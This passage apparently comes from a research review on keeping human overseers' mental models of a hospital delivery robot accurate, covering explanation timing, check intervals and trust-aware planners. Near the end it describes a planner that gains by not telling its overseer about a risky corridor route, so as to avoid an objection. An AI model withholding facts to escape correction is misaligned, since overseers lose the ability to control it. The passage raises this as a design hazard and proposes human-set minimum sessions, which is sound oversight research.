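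The first group taught the robot 81% of what it needed, compared with 73% for the second group and 68% for the third, which got no feedback. The advantage over the second group was significant only because Richter and colleagues used a one-sided test (t = 1.66), while the advantage over the third was clearer. The first group didn't feel that they understood the robot any better. When teachers rated whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, the three groups averaged 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 out of 5, with the first group lowest. Their understanding may still have improved, since self-ratings are a poor guide to it, but the experiment didn't test what they could predict.

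The formula also misses concepts that the teacher intended but the robot didn't learn. In one of Richter and colleagues' examples, a teacher wants to convey both different shapes and different colours, but the robot learns only about colours. They score this 0.5, but their formula gives 0, because the one thing the robot learned was intended. To get 0.5, they would have to divide by the two concepts the teacher intended. An overseer needs that version, because failing to learn an instruction, such as staying out of a ward, is at least as dangerous as learning something by accident.

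### Making the best route the expected one

A designer can sometimes remove the need for an explanation by changing the robot's surroundings, as with the restaurant barriers that Kulkarni and colleagues proposed. Their algorithm chose the barriers from 64 combinations of changes.

The researchers also tested the algorithm on other simulated planning problems, without human participants. When the human wrongly believed that a robot could move diagonally across a grid, ruling out some diagonal moves reduced the surprise score by 59% without limiting the robot, which had never been able to make those moves. In practice, a notice could be enough to rule them out. In the block-stacking problems, the surprise score fell by 85%, but the robot's plans became about 10% longer because the changes also restricted what it could do. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a robot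 in a cage is perfectly predictable but useless.

For the hospital robot, a sign on the service door saying the robot has access would be enough. The sign would reach everyone who walks past, including new staff, and remind people who had forgotten. If it took as much effort as ten explanations, it would save effort from the eleventh person who would otherwise have needed one. It would also leave the robot's route unchanged, whereas a design that lengthens every trip can add more delay than it is worth, because the delay continues after people's surprise fades.

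However, a sign and a barrier repair different parts of the overseer's model. The sign states a fact about the robot, which the overseer can use to predict other deliveries. The restaurant barriers lead customers to expect the right route, but customers don't learn from them that the robot is too wide for the gap. If the restaurant moved its tables, the same customers would again expect the robot to squeeze between them. Signs can also become outdated. If a technician cancelled the robot's pass but left the sign on the door, new staff who read it would still think the robot could get in.

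## When to repair the overseer's model

A sign, an explanation or a demonstration can correct the overseer's model of the robot, but the model may become wrong again if a technician changes the robot or the overseer forgets what they learned. Someone has to decide when to repeat the repair. It could happen at fixed intervals, when the robot estimates that the overseer's model differs too much from its own, when the overseer asks, or when the overseer fails to predict what the robot will do.

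| When the repair happens | What someone must know | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | Roughly how often the overseer's model goes wrong, and how much harm that does | A full session each time, even if nothing has changed | A change just after one session goes uncorrected until the next |
| When the estimated gap passes a threshold | What the overseer believes now | Little of the overseer's time, but constant tracking by the robot | The robot misjudges what the overseer believes |
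| When the overseer asks | Nothing in advance | Only the answers | People who wrongly think they understand don't ask |
| When the overseer fails a prediction test | The right answer to each question | A short test each time, and a full session after a failure | The test leaves out the case that matters |

### How long to wait between checks

Sheridan (1970), in *On how often the supervisor should sample*, gave a procedure for finding how long the supervisor of a process should wait before looking at it again in order to maximise a given payoff. After each look, the supervisor uses the new information to reset the controls as well as they can.

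The procedure uses preposterior analysis, estimating the value of information before getting it. The overseer lists what checking the robot might reveal, works out how much each finding would improve their next decision, and averages these gains, weighted by how likely each finding is. Suppose the hospital overseer needs 4 minutes to read the robot's log, and catching a change in its permissions saves 40 minutes. Reading the log saves time on average once the chance of a change exceeds 10%. If there is a 2% chance of a change before each delivery, the total chance passes 10% after six deliveries. Waiting somewhat longer might save even more time, so the procedure compares whole schedules for reading the log.

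People don't necessarily follow the best schedule. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, had people predict a randomly varying signal and penalized them for each sample and for the squared error of their predictions. The participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when those were best. Overseers of reliable automation, by contrast, usually look too seldom, perhaps because a reliable machine, unlike a random signal, doesn't seem to change.

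An overseer's problem also differs from Sheridan's because a look can make the overseer's model worse. For example, someone who watches the hospital robot go through the service door may draw the wrong conclusion. The equivalent of Sheridan's sample is therefore a session that corrects the overseer's beliefs.

### A simple interval model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A session incurs a loss of $c$ and removes any mismatch between the overseer's model and the robot's. Before each task, a new mismatch appears with probability $p$. Each task done under a mismatch incurs a loss of $h$, for example from needless interruptions and bad instructions.

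With a session every $n$ tasks, the sessions cost $c/n$ per task. The chance that a mismatch appears between two sessions is about $np$, and on average it then affects about half of the $n$ tasks. This adds $hpn/2$ per task:

$$\text{cost per task} \approx \frac{c}{n} + \frac{hpn}{2}$$

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

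$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{hp}}$$

If a session takes 10 minutes, a mismatch adds 5 minutes to each task and $p$ is 0.02, the best interval is about 14 tasks. Sessions and mismatches together then take up about 1.4 minutes per task. Without sessions, an overseer who never works out the truth unaided would eventually lose 5 minutes on almost every task. The formula is an approximation for small $p$, and an exact calculation gives 16 tasks. The total time lost differs by less than 1%, so the interval doesn't need to be exact.

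| Situation | Best interval | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 14 tasks | 1.4 minutes |
| Mismatches appear a quarter as often | 28 tasks | 0.7 minutes |
| A session takes 1 minute | 4–5 tasks | 0.4 minutes |
| 1 mismatched task in 1,000 costs an extra 10,000 minutes | 8 tasks | 2.4 minutes |
| 1 mismatched task in 1,000 costs an extra 100,000 minutes | 3 tasks | 6.5 minutes |

The last two rows allow for rare but severe errors, such as an infection on the isolation ward that the overseer could have prevented. An extra 10,000 minutes on one task in 1,000 adds 10 minutes to the average, so $h$ rises from 5 to 15. Overseers who estimated $h$ from experience would often leave these errors out, because they would have a 61% chance of seeing none in 500 tasks under a mismatch.

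When a single error would be unacceptable, minimising the average cost may be the wrong aim. The designer could instead limit how often the overseer works with an inaccurate model. With a session every 14 tasks, the overseer's model is inaccurate in about 14% of tasks. Keeping that share below 5% would take a session every 4 tasks.

The probability $p$ is hard to know because a mismatch is, by definition, something the overseer hasn't noticed, so only the sessions reveal it. Suppose the hospital holds 20 sessions, one every 14 deliveries, and 5 of them uncover a mismatch. At ten deliveries a day, this takes four weeks. The results fit any $p$ between about 0.007 and 0.047, so the best interval could be anywhere from 9 to 25 tasks. Because the best interval depends on the square root of $p$, a sevenfold uncertainty about $p$ becomes less than a threefold uncertainty about the interval. But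 sessions reveal only the mismatches they are designed to find, so the estimate of $p$ will tend to be too low.

$p$ jumps when a technician updates the robot or issues a new pass, so sessions scheduled using the average $p$ would come too late. Any change to the robot is a good reason to hold a session straight away.

### Do the sessions use up what trust saves?

The trust-based planner is meant to save time, but frequent sessions would use up some of that time. We can estimate how much by combining the interval model with figures from Zahedi and Sreedharan's experiment, in which participants took about 3 minutes to watch one round. At the estimated monitoring rates, raising trust from the lowest level to the highest reduces watching from 72% of tasks to 23%, which saves about 1.5 minutes per task.

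A 10-minute session every 14 tasks takes 0.7 minutes per task, about half of that saving. Sessions held more than once every 7 tasks would take more time than the overseer saves by not watching. The objection is therefore correct for long and frequent sessions, but it is much weaker for a one-minute reminder every 4 or 5 tasks, which takes 0.2 minutes per task. The robot's shorter routes save more time, and the sessions protect that saving because an overseer who knows about the pass won't stop the robot at the service door.

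With the most severe errors in the table, the sessions alone take over 3 minutes per task under the best schedule, more than twice the watching time the overseer saves by trusting the robot. But that saving was illusory, because it left out the losses from the errors. For such a task, the overseer would do better to keep watching the robot or have someone change the task so that the error can't happen.

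### Waiting for the overseer to ask

Fixed sessions are often unnecessary. With the original numbers, there would be nothing to correct in three out of four. If the robot instead waits for questions, the overseer spends time only on what puzzles them, and nobody has to estimate $p$.

Some questions will rest on a mistake, as in the "false divergence" that Besch and colleagues allow for, where someone asks why the robot can't pick up an object that it can pick up. Correcting the questioner is quick. The larger problem is the questions people don't ask because, like the care-centre staff, they have become more confident but hardly more accurate.

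Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, describe why people who misjudge how much to trust a machine may keep misjudging it. They will revise their trust only when they get new evidence, but they won't get it until they change their behaviour, for example by checking the machine's work, so something else has to prompt that change.

Questions are still useful alongside other methods. Lee and colleagues cite Qian and Unhelkar (2022), who let people request demonstrations of an AI system's behaviour. Combining the requested demonstrations with ones the system selected gave the best results.

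### Prompts triggered by overtrust

To test such a prompt, Okamura and Yamada had people use a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone judge the image or checked it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm reduced this to 50%, while people who checked the images themselves were right 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout.

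One group had only the indicator. The other four also got a prompt if they chose the drone during the storm and had already done so at one of the previous two checkpoints.

| Prompt | Images people checked themselves in the storm | Overall accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 37% | 62% |
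| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 63% | 72% |

People who got no prompt kept relying on the drone, although they could see and hear the storm and the indicator showed the drop in reliability. They checked 15% of the images themselves in good weather and not significantly more during the storm. Of the prompts, only the written message led people to check significantly more images than the group without a prompt.

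Accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups, but it improved with the written message by about as much as the extra checking should produce. If people check 63% of images with 86% accuracy and leave the rest to a drone with 50% accuracy, they should get 73% right. If they check only 22%, they should get 58% right.

The analysis excluded 78 of the 194 participants because they flew off course and ran out of time. A more basic limit is that participants could follow the advice without learning why the drone had become unreliable. The experiment shows that a well-timed message can make people check more, but they may not understand the drone any better.

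The researchers controlled the weather, so the program also had exact information about when the drone was worse than a person. A hospital robot with the wrong destination in its records would have no basis for warning anyone. It could still respond to simpler facts that don't depend on having the right destination, such as whether the overseer has watched any deliveries since the last update.

### Tracking what the overseer knows

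Overseers' behaviour may show that they rely on a robot too much, but not which of their beliefs is wrong. To identify the wrong belief, the robot needs a running estimate of the overseer's model. *GOMA* (2024) describes a robot that updates such an estimate whenever it exchanges messages with a person, and also considers what the person could have seen. The robot in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* stores its own model and its estimate of the user's in the same form, so it can compare them part by part to decide what to say.

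Many differences between the overseer's beliefs and the robot's won't matter for the next task, so the robot shouldn't decide when to speak up by counting them. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) presents a planner that looks for relevant differences in belief and schedules the least communication it can to correct them. The hospital robot could similarly stay silent about the steep ramp until it had a delivery for the west ward.

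Over long periods, the robot must also allow for forgetting. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, built a system that records each fact it has explained to a user and when. It estimates the probability that the user still remembers the fact after time $t$ as

$$P = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast the user forgets. When the user asks a question, the system first writes a full explanation and looks for related facts in its record. If it finds any, it shortens the explanation, cutting more when the user probably still remembers.

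In tests with simulated users, explanations of familiar topics became 39% shorter a week after the first conversation and 26% shorter after a month. Explanations of new topics, which should have stayed the same length, became only 3% to 4% shorter. At this setting, the system found about half of the relevant facts in its record, so it would sometimes repeat a full explanation unnecessarily. These tests don't show whether shorter explanations help anyone understand a robot better. Gebellí and colleagues plan a long-term study in which only some participants get personalised explanations.

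A robot could use the same formula to decide when to offer an unprompted reminder. If an overseer has an 80% chance of remembering a fact after a week, the chance falls to 50% after about 22 days. The robot could remind them then, or sooner for a fact that protects patients. But it would need a realistic forgetting rate, which probably varies between people and between facts.

*GOMA* and the system from Gebellí and colleagues also assume that people learn what the robot tells them. If the hospital robot mentioned its pass while the overseer was on the phone, it would record that the overseer knew about the pass and might not mention it again for weeks.

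### Testing the overseer's predictions

A prediction test checks this assumption. Lee and colleagues' robot chooses test questions that look different from its demonstrations, so that people can't pass just by recognising a familiar picture. After a wrong answer, it keeps teaching and testing until the person succeeds. If someone's answers conflict strongly with the robot's estimate of their beliefs, it resets the estimate. The tests are also meant to teach, since education research finds that people learn more when they spend part of their study time being tested.

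Tests can reduce the time spent on repair because only people who fail need a full session. In the interval model, suppose a test takes 1 minute and always detects a mismatch, and a 10-minute session follows each failure. The best schedule is then a test every 5 tasks, with a total loss of about 0.7 minutes per task, half the loss from holding full sessions every 14 tasks. Even if each test had a 30% chance of missing a mismatch, the loss would rise only to about 0.9 minutes per task, because a later test would usually find the mismatch.

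This calculation assumes that misses are random. A test with no question about the isolation ward would miss the same false belief every time. The overseer would keep passing and might become more confident. A robot that writes its own questions can't ask about facts missing from its model, and it will mark a correct answer wrong if its own information is out of date. Someone else should write some of the questions, particularly those about places the robot must not go.

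Researchers do not appear to have tested scheduled repair of an overseer's model, but an older experiment on attention comes close. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people monitored an automated engine display during three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation while also steering and managing fuel. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes. In another group, only those who had monitored poorly did so. The remaining participants left the task to the automation throughout.

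Every group detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual work, the groups that took over, either on schedule or only after poor performance, both detected significantly more. This supports intervening at fixed times as well as after a failed test. However, Parasuraman and colleagues measured whether people noticed failures, not what they believed about the automation, and had at most 40 minutes left to see whether the benefit lasted. Doing a delivery by hand might make the hospital overseer more alert, but they wouldn't learn about the robot's pass from it.

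### Spreading an explanation over a task

Timing also matters within a single task, where a robot can explain everything at the start or each fact shortly before it becomes relevant. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) tested both approaches on 150 people who supervised a simulated Mars rover. The participants didn't know that the rover had limited storage or had to calibrate its camera. They judged whether each of the rover's 30 actions was questionable while also solving spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were errors the researchers had inserted at random.

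Three groups received facts in stages, just before the actions those facts explained. For the first group, all the actions so far had to make sense at each stage. For the second, only the next action had to make sense. For the third, the actions so far had to make sense as the start of at least one of several equally good plans. A fourth group got the whole explanation at the start, and a fifth got the same facts at random times.

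Zakershahrak and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to identify the two errors, 56 people in all. The sizes of the remaining groups show how many were excluded from each group.

| When people got the facts | Excluded, out of 30 | Actions the rest questioned | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 11 | 7.3 | 80% |
| At random times | 11 | 8.8 | 75% |
| In stages, to explain all actions so far | 10 | 5.3 | 86% |
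| In stages, to explain the next action | 12 | 5.3 | 85% |
| In stages, to fit any equally good plan | 12 | 4.9 | 87% |

People who got the facts in stages questioned fewer harmless actions and reported a lower mental workload. People who got the facts at random times did worse than those who got them all at once, so splitting up the explanation was not enough to produce the benefit.

The excluded numbers are more important for oversight. About 37% of the people who got the facts at the start or at random times failed to identify the errors, compared with 38% of those who got the facts in stages. Well-timed explanations reduced false alarms but apparently did not help people catch real errors. Fewer false alarms might still help people catch errors over a longer period, but this experiment was too short to test that.

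The order of the facts may matter too. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) gives the example of two friends planning a trip to the shops. One says that her car is ready and the rain will stop, then mentions that the shops are closed for a holiday. The cost of the best plan falls from 5 to 1, then rises to 9 when they have to visit a park instead. If she mentions the holiday first, the cost rises from 5 to 10, then falls to 9. The changes add up to 12 in the first order and 6 in the second.

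Zhang and Zakershahrak propose choosing the order with the smallest changes, on the theory that each change takes mental effort. They did not test this on people. In a repair session, the hospital robot might apply this by mentioning the steep ramp together with its pass, before the overseer starts to expect the robot to take the short route to the west ward.

### Adding repair to the trust-based planner

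Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner can't choose when to repair the overseer's model, because it tracks only trust. The extension below is a possible design, not a published system.

Each state would combine a trust level with a variable, $m$, that indicates whether the overseer's model is accurate or mismatched. With four trust levels, this gives eight states. Before each task, an accurate model becomes mismatched with probability $p$. Besides the expected plan and its optimal plan, the robot can choose a repair, which takes some time and makes the overseer's model accurate again.

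In the earlier hospital example, the short route had an average cost of $6 + 10\omega$ when the overseer didn't know about the pass. With an accurate model, the cost would be 6. A repair therefore saves $10\omega$ per task until the next mismatch. Leaving aside changes in trust, its total value to the robot is

$$\frac{10\,\omega}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

At the highest trust level, $\omega$ is 0.233. With $p$ at 0.02, a repair is worth about 20 steps of effort to the robot if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but less than 5 if $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the overseer watched only 5% of tasks, a repair would be worth about 4 steps even with $\gamma$ at 0.9. The robot gains least from correcting an overseer who rarely watches, although that overseer has the fewest chances to discover the truth alone.

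To remove this incentive, the designer could add the expected cost of errors that the overseer fails to stop:

$$e\,L\,\bigl[1-\omega(i)\,H(m)\bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the chance of a real error in a task, $L$ is the loss from letting one through, and $H(m)$ is the share of errors the overseer stops when watching. Suppose $H$ is 93% with an accurate model and 50% with a mismatched one. At the lowest trust level, where the overseer watches 72% of tasks, repairing the model raises the share of all errors they stop from 36% to 67%. At the highest level, it raises the share from 12% to 22%, because they miss every error in the tasks they don't watch. The planner would therefore also need a way to prompt the overseer to watch more often.

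The robot can't observe $m$ directly. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) deals with a similar problem by treating trust as a hidden variable. Its robot infers trust from the person's actions, keeps a probability for each possible level, and can act to reveal, change, or use trust. The extended planner could treat accuracy the same way and use prediction questions to estimate it.

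Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance that the overseer's model is mismatched. It asks the overseer a question that 80% of people with a mismatched model get wrong, but only 10% of people with an accurate one. A wrong answer raises the probability of a mismatch to 77%, and a right answer lowers it to 9%. The robot could hold a full session only after a wrong answer.

A planner that minimizes its total penalty might still avoid some necessary repairs. If the hospital robot tells the overseer that it uses the service corridor, the overseer may object because oxygen cylinders are stored there, and the robot would lose its short route. Unless the designer includes a penalty for that danger, the robot gets a lower total by saying nothing. The designer should set a minimum schedule of sessions that the planner can add to but not reduce, and have a person decide which facts those sessions must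 cover.
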